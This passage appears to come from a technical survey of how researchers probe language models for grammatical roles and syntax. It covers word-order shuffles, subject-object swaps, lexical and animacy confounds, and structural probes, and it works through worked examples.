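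Their example "robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away from "the robot paints the cat", so at θ = 1 it is e^(−2), or about 0.14, times as likely as the original. At this setting, a five-word sentence keeps its original order about 20% of the time. Anyone building a test set this way should discard these unchanged sentences, because they will raise the probe's score.

### Shuffling blocks and phrases

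In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) cut each sentence from left to right into blocks of *n* words (n-grams), with any leftover words in a shorter block. They then shuffled the blocks, keeping the word order inside each one. They used values of *n* from 1, which is a full shuffle, to 7.

A sentence of *T* words has *T* − 1 pairs of neighbouring words, and this method keeps at least *T* − ⌈*T*/*n*⌉ of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a ten-word sentence, which has nine pairs, the minimum is zero at *n* = 1, five at *n* = 2 and eight at *n* = 5.

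Grammatical roles may stay the same or change, depending on where the shuffle cuts the sentence. Alleman and colleagues give the example "The market's pessimism reflects the gloomy outlook in Detroit", counting *'s* as a word. Their shuffle with *n* = 4 only moves "in Detroit" to the front, so the roles stay the same. With *n* = 5, "the gloomy outlook in Detroit" comes first, which makes a readable object-first sentence. With *n* = 3, they get "The market's gloomy outlook in pessimism reflects the Detroit", where *outlook* looks like the subject. This variation did not matter for their main measurements, which compared vectors before and after the shuffle, but anyone probing for grammatical role would have to check the labels.

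Shuffling at several values of *n* is more informative than choosing one. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) does this with models' written reasoning and measures how much of the performance lost in a full word shuffle returns as *n* grows. If a grammar probe recovered most of its accuracy at *n* = 2 or 3, that would suggest it relies more on neighbouring words than on the structure of the whole clause.

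Blocks of fixed length ignore phrase boundaries. To test whether these boundaries matter, Alleman and colleagues used a phrase swap:

1. Take a treebank that divides sentences into phrases.
2. Choose two phrases that contain no smaller phrase and exchange them.
3. As a control, exchange two other stretches of the same lengths that cross phrase boundaries.

The control separates the effect of breaking phrases from the effect of the number of words moved. BERT's vectors changed less when the phrases stayed whole. As with block shuffles, the labels depend on the sentence. Swapping "the chef" and "the onion" is an argument swap, while swapping a time phrase and a place phrase would leave the subject and object unchanged.

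Alleman and colleagues also swapped adjacent words, either within a phrase or across a phrase boundary. Each word moves at most one place, so distance can't explain a difference between the two conditions. Word-pair frequency could explain it, since words in the same phrase tend to occur together more often. They therefore compared frequent and infrequent pairs separately, and in both groups swaps across a boundary changed BERT's vectors more than swaps within a phrase.

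When researchers compare vectors or labels after any of these shuffles, they need to match each word with itself, not with the word now in its old position.

### Permutations based on word class and dependency links

*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) defines three permutations that leave punctuation in place and work for any language with a suitable treebank. Feldman, Barak and Peng used them to test whether a model could recover a hidden word, but the same permutations can produce sentences for a probe.

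- **Full:** Shuffle all the words.
- **Content words only:** Shuffle the nouns, proper names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among their own positions. Leave function words such as *the* where they are, and drop sentences in which nothing moved.
- **Head and dependent:** Go through the heads from left to right. For each one, pick one of its dependents at random and exchange the two words. Carry out each exchange on the result of the last, but keep using the original dependency tree.

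The content words in "The chef chopped the onion" are *chef*, *chopped* and *onion*. They can be reordered in five ways, one of which gives "The onion chopped the chef". Shuffling the content words of this sentence therefore swaps its arguments one time in five, which reverses their labels.

In the head-dependent version, *chef* first swaps with *The*, giving "chef The chopped the onion". Then *chopped* swaps with one of its two nouns. If that noun is *onion*, the result is "chef The onion the chopped". Finally, *onion* swaps with its own article, giving "chef The the onion chopped". The sentence is no longer grammatical, but *chef* still comes before *onion*, as it would if *chopped* had swapped with *chef* instead. A first-noun rule would therefore still give the original labels.

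Feldman and colleagues tested XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. In English, it recovered the hidden word 30.3% of the time in the original sentences, 16.6% with content words shuffled, 7.9% after head-dependent swaps and 0.6% after a full shuffle. But the head-dependent swaps moved 46% of the English words and the content-word shuffle only 16%, which may explain much of the difference between those two scores. The scores therefore don't establish that links between heads and dependents matter more than the order of content words. The same problem affects comparisons between languages. Head-dependent swaps generally did less damage in German than in English, but they also moved only 34% of the German words. A fairer comparison would match the share of words moved, much as Alleman and colleagues matched the lengths of their phrases.

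It also helps to hold the random choices constant. Feldman and colleagues used the same permutation of each sentence for both models, then repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

### Reversals and fixed shuffles

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, apply fixed rules in nine languages. Here are their reorderings, applied to the example sentence and numbering its words from 1 to 5:

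| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Full reversal | onion the chopped chef The |
| Reversal after a marker, here placed after *chef* | The chef (marker) onion the chopped |
| Exchange words 1 and 3 | chopped chef The the onion |
| Exchange the words within each pair (1 and 2, 3 and 4) | chef The the chopped onion |
| One fixed order for each sentence length, here 4, 3, 1, 5, 2 | the chopped The onion chef |

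In the study, the full reversal includes a marker too. Kallini and colleagues also use an even-odd shuffle, which puts the even-numbered words first, then the odd-numbered ones. They count from zero, so the example becomes "The chopped onion chef the". *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) defines a shuffle with the same name but counts from one, which gives "chef the The chopped onion". Researchers repeating such a test should check how the shuffle is defined.

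Fixed rules let anyone reproduce the sentences and undo the changes, but they do not remove position cues. Under the last rule in the table, the second word of every five-word sentence ends up last. A probe trained on such sentences could learn where subjects tend to appear. Drawing a new random order for each sentence removes that cue.

Reversing the word order of a simple English clause keeps every phrase together and every neighbouring pair adjacent, but puts the object before the subject. A rule that labels the first noun as the subject therefore gives the wrong answer each time. Reversed sentences are not equivalent to real object-first sentences, though, because a string like "onion the chopped chef The" is not English. If a probe fails on it, the language model may simply not have recognised the structure.

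### Faults in the new sentences

Automatic reordering can introduce cues or errors unrelated to the question. For example, swapping the nouns in "The chefs chop the onion" gives "The onion chop the chefs", where the plural verb still suggests that *chefs* is the subject. To avoid this agreement problem, researchers can choose nouns of the same number, correct the verb, or use past-tense verbs like *chopped*, which have the same form with singular and plural subjects. Swapping only the nouns can also leave the wrong articles, as when "A chef chopped an onion" becomes "A onion chopped an chef".

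English pronouns often carry case, so when "He chopped the onion" becomes "The onion chopped he", *he* still looks like a subject. One can change *he* to *him*, but then the two sentences no longer contain exactly the same words. Leaving out clauses with such pronouns avoids this but removes most English transitive clauses.

Filters miss some garbled sentences. In a random sample of swapped sentences from Papadimitriou and colleagues, one contains "Professor interviewed Assistant Wikinews", because the swap split the title "Assistant Professor". Swaps can also leave modifiers with the wrong noun, as in the sentence where a moving energy "exchanges its kinetic body for potential energy". A probe could fail on these sentences because they are garbled, even if it handles cleaner swaps.

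Other swaps create little conflict between the lexical cues and the new roles. For example, "His art perfectly combines painting and Chinese calligraphy" becomes "His painting perfectly combines art and Chinese calligraphy", which still makes sense. Researchers can measure the conflict with the static-embedding baseline and report results separately for the swapped nouns that are non-prototypical in their new roles.

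Capital letters and punctuation can reveal the original order. One sentence in the sample now begins with a lower-case "area" and has "Alteration" in the middle. The BERT version in that study ignored capitals, but GPT-2 does not. Mayer Martins and colleagues lowercased all words and deleted punctuation to remove these hints. They also shuffled whole words instead of the pieces a tokenizer splits them into, which affects how much of the original order survives.

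Short sentences are a problem for full shuffles. When *T* words are shuffled at random, each original neighbouring pair has a 1/*T* chance of staying together in the same order, which is 20% for a five-word sentence and 5% for a 20-word sentence. Related words also stay fairly close together in a short sentence, because two random positions are on average (*T* + 1)/3 places apart, which is only two places when there are five words.

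Mohammadi and colleagues found the same effect in real text. In spoken sentences averaging about 12 words, a full shuffle increased the average distance between a word and its head from 2.49 to 3.34. In book sentences averaging 47 words, it rose from 3.16 to 15.26. A probe that still works after a full shuffle of short sentences may be using links between words and their heads that the shuffle barely disturbed. Alleman and colleagues block-shuffled only sentences of at least ten words.

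### Languages that mark roles by case

These labeling rules assume that word order determines the roles, as it mostly does in English. In Czech, "Robot maluje kočku" means that the robot paints the cat. Mayer Martins and colleagues note that all six orders of these three words are acceptable and keep that core meaning, because the ending of *kočku* marks it as the object. Exchanging the two nouns therefore doesn't reverse their roles unless their endings are changed too.

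In German, whether a swap changes who does what to whom can depend on whether the articles move with the nouns. "Der Koch schneidet den Apfel" means "the cook cuts the apple". Exchanging only the nouns gives "Der Apfel schneidet den Koch", which means "the apple cuts the cook". Exchanging the full noun phrases gives "Den Apfel schneidet der Koch", which still means "the cook cuts the apple". A program that worked for English could therefore mislabel every such sentence.

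Languages with flexible word order also offer better tests of position cues. Taktasheva and colleagues note that Russian allows all six orders of subject, verb and object, while English allows only subject-verb-object and object-subject-verb. Researchers can therefore build object-first sentences in Russian without using a rare construction. However, a probe that passes may be relying on case endings instead of word order. Endings are legitimate evidence of grammatical role, but they can reveal a noun's role even when the sentence is shuffled.

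Models do not necessarily use case to make up for lost word order. In Feldman and colleagues' experiment, a full shuffle reduced XLM-R's accuracy on Russian from 29.3% to 1.3%, nearly as severe a drop as in English. But the task was to recover a hidden word, which requires much more than knowing whether a visible noun is the subject. A role probe might still succeed on the same shuffled Russian sentences, because the endings that mark many of the roles remain.

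## Testing subject and object probes on swapped sentences

In 2022, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested probes on BERT and GPT-2 using sentences with the subject and object swapped. Researchers later reused these sentences, disputed what the result meant, and ran similar tests with nouns that fit either role equally well.

### Accuracy on ordinary sentences

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained each probe for 20 passes over the nouns in its treebank, using only subjects and objects of transitive verbs. A probe therefore has to label every noun "subject" or "object", even if it is neither.

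They sorted the nouns by prototypicality using the static-embedding probe. A noun counted as a prototypical subject if its probability of being a subject was above 0.5, and as a prototypical object otherwise. In their abstract, Papadimitriou and colleagues describe the non-prototypical cases as inanimate subjects and animate objects, but the sorting did not use animacy directly. An inanimate noun such as *company*, which is often a subject in news text, could well count as a prototypical subject.

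On prototypical nouns, the BERT probes were accurate in every layer, starting with the input vectors, which contain only the word and its position. On non-prototypical nouns, the probes on early layers mostly relied on the word's meaning and gave the wrong role, and accuracy rose gradually over the first half of the network. The results for GPT-2 were similar.

### Why accuracy on non-prototypical nouns starts at zero

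Part of this rise comes from how the study chose the nouns. It defined non-prototypical nouns as those the static probe gets wrong, so the probe's accuracy has to be 0% on them and 100% on the prototypical nouns, and neither figure is a finding about BERT.

The selection also affects the results for later layers. With only two labels, a probe is right about a non-prototypical noun exactly when it disagrees with the static probe. A probe with random outputs would disagree half the time, so accuracy would rise from 0% to 50% without the probe using any information. A score below 50% could therefore simply mean that a layer has lost some of the lexical cue.

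Accuracy above 50% is better evidence, but mistakes by the static probe can also raise it. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so a probe with 64 hidden units has about 49,000 weights in its first layer alone. With only 1,728 training nouns, the static probe probably misjudged some nouns that a better-trained probe would have classified correctly from their meaning. Suppose it labels *violinist* as an object because few musicians appeared in the training sentences. Every use of *violinist* as a subject then counts as non-prototypical. A later probe could classify these uses correctly just by recognising that violinists are people, and would appear to have detected grammar.

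Researchers can reduce this problem by sorting the nouns with information independent of the probes under test, such as how often each noun is a subject in a large corpus. The static probe's accuracy on non-prototypical nouns would then be an empirical result, probably low but not zero.

### Accuracy on swapped sentences

The swapped sentences avoid this selection effect, because Papadimitriou and colleagues did not use the static probe to choose them. They kept every pair that passed their filters for pronouns, number, compounds and names, including clauses whose nouns were already in unexpected roles. They reasoned that even these clauses make more sense before the swap than after. A clause about an onion making a chef cry has an inanimate subject and an animate object, but it is much more plausible than one about a chef making an onion cry.

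They then applied the probes from the first experiment without retraining them. In the higher layers, the probes labelled both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. The study also plotted the average probability of "subject" at each layer for nouns that were objects in the original sentences, and for the same nouns after the swap made them subjects. The two averages clearly separated across BERT's layers, whereas a probe that used only the words would have produced identical averages. This is good evidence that something in BERT's vectors depends on word order.

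But averages can make a probe look more consistent than it is. Suppose a probe assigns every label a probability of 0 or 1. It labels 60% of the nouns correctly in both versions, 20% as "subject" in both, and 20% as "object" in both. The average probability of "subject" then rises from 0.2 in the original sentences to 0.8 in the swapped ones, and accuracy is 80% on each. Yet the probe's label changes with the swap for only 60% of the nouns. A stricter score would count a noun as correct only when the probe labels it correctly in both versions.

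The swap is also a weaker control for GPT-2 than for BERT. BERT's vector for *onion* can draw on the same words in both versions, and only their order differs. GPT-2's vectors draw only on earlier words. In "The chef chopped the onion", the vector for *onion* can include information about *chef* and *chopped*, but in "The onion chopped the chef" the only earlier word is *The*. A probe could therefore pass by labeling a noun "object" whenever its vector contains information about an earlier verb. That rule works well in simple English clauses, but it depends on which words the vector can draw on, and the swap was supposed to hold those constant.

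### Whether the local shuffle rules out a position cue

A probe can also pass a swap test by using position alone, as the imaginary first-noun probe would. Papadimitriou and colleagues checked for this with their local shuffle. Accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance in both models, while accuracy on prototypical nouns stayed steady across the layers. They concluded that a noun's rough position is not enough to override the lexical cue.

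Their paper gives two conflicting accounts of how they trained the probes for this experiment. According to the introduction, they trained the probes in all the experiments on standard data, and tested the probes in this one on shuffled sentences. According to the section on the experiment, they both trained and tested the probes on shuffled sentences. The second account is probably correct, since it is more detailed and mentions the training again when giving the result.

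Probes trained only on ordinary sentences might have failed on shuffled ones because of distribution shift, even if the vectors still contained usable information about position. Probes trained on shuffled sentences have a chance to learn whatever position cues remain, so their failure is stronger evidence against a simple position rule.

Shuffling a sentence so that no word moves more than two places affects some position rules more than others. "The chef chopped the onion" has 31 such orders if the two articles count as different words. *Onion* comes before *chef* in only 3 of them, so if all 31 are equally likely, the rule "the first noun is the subject" still works about 90% of the time. But *chef* comes after *chopped* in 12 of them, so the rule "a noun before the verb is the subject" would get *chef* right only 61% of the time.

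The control is thus reasonable evidence against the first-noun rule but weak evidence against any verb-based rule, because shuffling destroys much of the information such a rule needs. It doesn't completely rule out even the first-noun rule, because lexical cues predict most of the training labels, so a probe may give little weight to position even when its input includes that information. BERT may also represent a noun's position less clearly in a sentence that makes no sense. Object-first sentences would test both rules better.

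The near-chance score of about 50% is a little odd, because a probe that used only the words should score close to 0% on non-prototypical nouns, as the static probe does. Since the shuffled-sentence probes remained accurate on prototypical nouns, their predictions must have differed from the static probe's far more often on nouns in unexpected roles. Some of these nouns are probably borderline cases on which two words-only probes could easily differ, but the vectors may also have kept some information about the original roles.

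### What changes in a noun's vector after a swap

A probe that responds to word order could still be detecting something other than grammatical role. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (Chronis, Mahowald and Erk, 2023) examines how BERT's vector for a noun changes when the noun moves between subject and object. It uses 486 sentences from the earlier swap test and their swapped versions. In one pair, "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" becomes a sentence in which a head sticks her chambermaid around the corner.

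Chronis and colleagues first trained a small network to convert BERT's vectors into ratings on 65 features of meaning, such as "Human", "Body" and "Biomotion" (the movement of living things). The training data were ratings of 535 English words. These ratings describe words in general, not words in particular sentences, so they included no labels for subjects or objects. The researchers then applied the network to the nouns in each sentence.

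In the natural sentences, subjects scored higher than objects on features related to animacy, as expected. When the nouns swapped roles, the original subjects lost much of their high scores and the original objects gained. BERT's vector for *head* therefore resembles that of a living thing slightly more when *head* is the subject.

Chronis and colleagues next tried to predict each noun's role from its feature scores with a logistic regression. They reached 80% accuracy on natural sentences and 73% on swapped ones. Their wording suggests that one regression handled both kinds of sentence. If so, its average was 76.5%, compared with the 50% that a words-only classifier would get over the pairs. (A regression fitted only to swapped sentences could do well by learning that people tend to be objects, so it would show much less.)

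They could also predict whether a noun came from a natural or a swapped sentence, with 70% accuracy for subjects and 71% for objects. So the vector of an unlikely subject still differs from that of a typical one after a swap. It reflects the word's usual role as well as its new one, which is also a reason to expect role probes to do somewhat worse on swapped sentences.

### The animacy objection

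If a noun seems more animate in subject position, a role probe might be detecting animacy instead of the role. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) raised a similar objection in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. Papadimitriou and colleagues had swapped whatever nouns the treebank contained, so Lee and colleagues argued that the probes' success might depend on properties such as animacy and frequency, which models learn easily from text, and not on a general representation of roles. They cited earlier work in which models gave "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher", but showed this kind of preference only when one participant was animate and the other was not.

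A noun's usual animacy and its frequency are the same before and after the swap, so they can't explain the swap result on their own. They could explain it only if BERT combined them with the context. For example, *chopped* usually has a living subject, so BERT might adjust the vector for *onion* to resemble that of a living thing when the onion does the chopping, and the probe could detect the adjustment. BERT would still have to use word order to adjust the right noun, so the words alone can't explain the result. But this possibility leaves open whether the probe would still work if both nouns were animate.

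More recent models also respond to animacy in context. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B on pairs of sentence beginnings such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing. Each model preferred the right kind of noun for both beginnings in 45% to 50% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. Punzo and colleagues also found connections inside each model that produce this preference, but these only partly explained performance on other animacy tasks.

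A role probe can also detect animacy easily. *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking* (2026) trained separate linear probes on the final-layer vectors of subjects and objects. Both kinds of probe distinguished animate from inanimate nouns with high accuracy, and the subject probes did slightly better. Since the same vectors contain this information, a probe trained on ordinary subjects and objects may well use it.

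Lee and colleagues tried to remove the confound with sentences from experiments on human readers, which control for animacy. One of their 120 swap items contrasts "which customer the waitress served" with the less plausible "which waitress the customer served". For each layer, they trained a logistic regression on the verb's vector to predict whether the verb was plausible in its context. They kept both versions of an item in either the training or the test data, so a words-only probe would again score 50%.

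On swapped sentences, probe accuracy stayed near chance for GPT-2 small, reached about 70% for GPT-2 medium and BERT-large, and reached 80% to 90% for RoBERTa-large. Accuracy for the larger models rose mainly in the middle layers, and RoBERTa's fell from 90% to 70% towards the end of the network. Replacing one noun with a less suitable one, instead of swapping the two, gave broadly similar accuracy.

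All the models scored almost perfectly on a third set of 96 items, in which the verb changed form, as when a meal "was devoured" or "was devouring". We can learn little about roles from these scores, because a probe can solve the task by detecting the ending *-ing*.

The swap scores of the larger models partly answer the objection, since neither the words alone nor a difference in animacy should produce them. However, to predict plausibility in the example, the vector has to reflect both the roles and the fact that waitresses usually serve customers, not the other way round. GPT-2 small might represent the roles correctly and still fail because it lacks this knowledge.

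To investigate this possibility, Lee and colleagues looked at attention heads, the components of a transformer that set how much each word's vector draws on each of the others. In GPT-2 small and RoBERTa-large, they selected the head that gave the most attention from the verb to its subject. Its average attention on the swap items was as follows:

| Model | To the subject: plausible | To the subject: implausible | To the object: plausible | To the object: implausible |
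|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Attention to the subject hardly changed when the nouns swapped roles. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models probably distinguish the roles, but that some use this distinction poorly when representing the verb. But a position cue could produce the same numbers. In the waitress example, the subject comes directly before the verb in both versions, so a head that attends to the nearest noun would also show little change.

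### Reversible sentences

Denning and colleagues ran two experiments with reversible sentences. For the first, they started from 94 active sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", and wrote four versions of each:

| Version | Who saved whom | Construction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | Same | Active | The attorney rescued the writer |
| Passive | Same | Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer |
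| Argument swap | Reversed | Active | The author saved the lawyer |
| Near-synonyms, swapped and passive | Reversed | Passive | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

In this first experiment, Denning and colleagues took one vector for each sentence from BERT, GPT-2 small, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon. For BERT, they used the vector at a special marker that precedes the sentence. For the other models, which process each token using only the text up to that point, they used the vector at the final full stop. They compared each version with the original directly, without a probe, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.

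In all four models, the swap was more similar to the original than the passive was. If the vectors mainly reflected who saved whom, the passive would have been more similar. The swap would be closer for an estimated 95% to 100% of such sentence sets in BERT, and for 77% to 91% in Llama 2. This pattern appeared in the last layer and held across the others.

People gave the opposite judgment. Denning and colleagues analysed similarity ratings from 117 participants, who judged the passive to be much more similar to the original than the swap was. They rated the swap no more similar to the original than the version that changed the words, roles and construction.

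A passive changes the construction and adds *was* and *by*, while a swap only exchanges two nouns. The comparison shows that reversing the roles changes the models' vectors less than those other differences do, although the roles matter more to people. The vectors could still contain role information.

In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for role information that might be confined to a small part of the vector. They used the 1,200 sentences about giving, whose 12 constructions rule out simple shortcuts. For each pair of sentences about the same people, they subtracted one vector from the other. They then trained a linear classifier on these differences to predict whether the two sentences had the same giver and recipient. They trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits.

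Many of the scores were significantly better than chance, but most were below 60%. Accuracy was highest at the fifth layer of GPT-2, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 67%. At that layer, it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions were in the test, and it was at chance or worse in nearly 35% of the splits. The accuracy of a classifier with a general representation of giver and recipient should not vary that much. This classifier seems more likely to have learned cues that work for certain combinations of constructions.

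BERT's attention heads did better. For each head, Denning and colleagues trained the same type of classifier on ten attention weights between the giver, the recipient, the verb and the thing given. The fifth head in the eleventh layer reached 79% accuracy, and its accuracy stayed between about 78% and 80% however many features of the construction differed between the two sentences. In most constructions, the verb and the thing given attended more to the giver than to the recipient.

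The researchers chose this head as the best of 144, so its score is probably slightly too high. However, many other heads also beat chance after a correction for the number of tests. For comparison, about 70% of human participants rated pairs with the same roles as more similar, at least when the constructions differed in only one or two respects. That figure measures people's unprompted sense of similarity, and would presumably be higher if they had been asked who gave what to whom.

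### Why sentence similarity and a noun probe can disagree

Papadimitriou and colleagues could read roles from BERT's vectors with high accuracy, while Denning and colleagues found only a weak signal in vectors from a BERT model of the same size. These results are compatible because the two methods measure different things.

Cosine similarity depends on the whole vector, but a probe can use a single direction in it. Suppose a sentence vector has three numbers. The first is 4 and stands for the words, the second is 2 for an active sentence and −2 for a passive, and the third is 1 if the lawyer saves the author and −1 if the author saves the lawyer. The original sentence is (4, 2, 1), the swap is (4, 2, −1) and the passive is (4, −2, 1). The original has a similarity of 19/21, or 0.90, with the swap, but 13/21, or 0.62, with the passive. Judging by similarity, roles seem to have little effect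 on these vectors, yet a probe that reads the third number gets every role right.

The two methods also read different vectors. A probe on the vector for *onion* only has to find the role of the onion, but a sentence vector has to record which noun goes with which role. Imagine that a model adds a tag *s* to the vector of every subject and a tag *t* to that of every object. Adding up the two nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" gives

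(*chef* + *s*) + (*onion* + *t*),

and after the swap it gives

(*onion* + *s*) + (*chef* + *t*),

which is exactly the same vector. A probe on either noun could read the tag perfectly, but no method could recover the roles from the sum. Denning and colleagues also tried averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence and got similar results, which is what one would expect if the models stored roles in this way. It is not direct evidence that they do.

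The classifier in the second experiment also had a harder task than identifying the giver. Suppose one direction in the vector has the value 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's vector from another's gives 0 in this direction if the giver is the same, and 2 or −2 if the givers differ, depending on which vector comes first. A linear classifier has only one boundary, so it can't put 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other. It could use this direction fully only if the researchers ordered the pairs so that the sign was always the same. A classifier could therefore score poorly on "same or different?" even if a classifier could score well on "who is the giver?".

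*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested grammatical roles directly, by training linear probes on 23,717 sentences to identify the subject, verb and object from one vector for the whole sentence. The probes chose from 77 nouns and 5 verbs, and they were nearly perfect for two newer models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and EmbeddingGemma. For ModernBERT, only the object probe did worse than that. If the nouns appear in both roles, as the single list of 77 labels suggests, a probe that detected only which words were present could narrow the answer to two nouns but not choose between them. Word position could still be enough to identify the right one. The contrast with the earlier experiment may also be partly due to the models, since these are designed to produce useful sentence vectors.

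### Tests on larger models in 2026

Researchers have continued to probe for roles without controlling for lexical cues. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports that pretraining raised F1 scores for semantic roles by 12 to 19 points over untrained copies of the same networks, which had up to 57 million parameters. Pretraining also teaches a model what words mean, so part of the gain could reflect better lexical cues.

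McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a specific proposal for how one vector could store several words together with their roles. Their formula for the vector is

*W*(Σ *f_i* ⊗ *r_i*) + *b*.

Here *f_i* is a vector for a word and *r_i* is a vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a grid of numbers. *W* and *b* turn the sum of these grids into a vector of the right size. For example, say that *chef* is (1, 0), *onion* is (0, 1), "subject" is (1, 0) and "object" is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the grids for "The chef chopped the onion" add up to one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those for the swapped sentence add up to one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The two sentences therefore still differ after addition, unlike with the tags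 in the earlier example.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to vectors from seven language models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-20b. Replacing a model's own vectors with the fitted ones often changed its behaviour little. When they moved *clever* from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula even worked for *scientist* as a subject when the sentences used for fitting had included that word only in other roles. These interventions show that the models use the role information.

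In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) ran a probing test more like the original swap test, though not a replication of it. They probed Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT for whether a person in the sentence was the agent, who performs the action, or the patient, who undergoes it. Each person appeared in both roles and, within each role, in both positions. For instance, the doctor is the agent in both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", and swapping the two nouns in each sentence makes the doctor the patient. Over all four sentences, a words-only probe and a first-noun probe would each score 50%.

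The main test set had 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. Besides actives and passives, it included clefts, relative clauses and sentences about giving. The linear probes achieved these accuracies:

| Vector and test | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of sentence, same pair as in training | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
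| End of sentence, new pair | 28.3% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| The noun itself, new pair | 59.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |

The second row shows that the probes had learned something tied to particular nouns, such as the difference between sentences where the doctor acts and sentences where the nurse acts. The top row alone would suggest that these models encode agent and patient almost perfectly.

The formula from McCoy and colleagues suggests one way in which this could happen. Leaving aside *W*, the two role assignments for the first pair differ by (*doctor* − *nurse*) ⊗ (*agent* − *patient*), and those for the last pair differ by (*driver* − *passenger*) ⊗ (*agent* − *patient*). The overlap between these two directions, measured by their dot product, is

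[(*doctor* − *nurse*) · (*driver* − *passenger*)] × |*agent* − *patient*|².

If the differences between the nouns are unrelated, the first factor is zero and a probe trained on one pair is useless for the other. If the differences point in opposite directions, the probe will tend to give the wrong answer. This can happen even when the model represents "agent" in the same way for every noun. Dawlah and colleagues attributed the below-chance scores to the probing set-up, since the same reversal appeared in every part of the vectors they examined.

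A probe on the noun's own vector does not need to record who the other person is, which may be why it generalises better. Accuracies of 59% to 64% are still low, but they may underestimate what the vectors contain. When Dawlah and colleagues reduced the vectors to 16 random dimensions, accuracy on new pairs rose from 59.4% to 71.3% for Qwen but fell slightly for the Gemma models. Discarding most of a vector cannot add information about roles, so the Qwen probe trained on all 5,120 dimensions probably relied on details of the two pairs in its training data. Training on dozens of pairs instead of two would be a fairer test for all three models.

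The models' answers also suggest that the noun probes miss some information about roles. When Dawlah and colleagues asked who had performed the action, Gemma-3-27B-IT favoured the right person 99% of the time, compared with 88% for Gemma-3-12B and 79% for Qwen. But the probe for Gemma-3-27B-IT identified only 60% of the roles correctly for a new pair of nouns.

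## Testing tree probes when lexical cues are removed or held constant

A role probe labels one noun at a time, whereas a tree probe uses a sentence's word vectors to predict every link in its dependency tree. Researchers learn little about tree probes from swapping arguments, so they have mostly replaced the words or varied the construction instead.

### How a structural probe builds a tree

The best-known tree probe is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested on ELMo and BERT. It relies on the distance between two words in a tree, meaning the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef chopped the onion", *chef* is one link from *chopped* and two from *onion*. The probe consists of a single matrix *B*, which maps the vector *h* of each word to a new vector *Bh*. It estimates the tree distance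 between words *i* and *j* as the squared distance between their mapped vectors:

*d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*B*(*h_i* − *h_j*)‖².

Training adjusts *B* to minimise the absolute error between these estimates and the true tree distances in a treebank, summed over all pairs of words in each sentence. It divides each sentence's total error by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences don't dominate.

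Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because this worked better in practice. There is also a geometric reason to do it, which is that squared distances can fit any tree exactly. One set of mapped vectors that fits the example is:

| Word | Mapped vector |
|---|---|
| chopped | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| onion | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| the | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each link has its own coordinate, so the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. From *The* to *the* it is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, as in the tree. Unsquared distances can't match the tree even for a verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be one unit from the verb and two units from the others, so every pair would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for three points.

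Researchers then convert the estimated distances into a tree, usually the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the word pairs from closest to farthest and link each pair unless a path already connects them. UUAS is the share of the treebank's links that appear in this tree, ignoring their direction.

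Suppose a probe gives these estimates for the example, and larger ones for all other pairs:

| Pair | Estimated distance | Linked? | In the treebank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, chef | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| the, onion | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| chef, chopped | 1.2 | yes | yes |
| chopped, the | 1.4 | yes | no |
| chopped, onion | 1.6 | no, already connected | yes |

The probe finds three of the four correct links, so its UUAS is 75%. But its tree links each word to the next one, which requires no knowledge of the words or the grammar.

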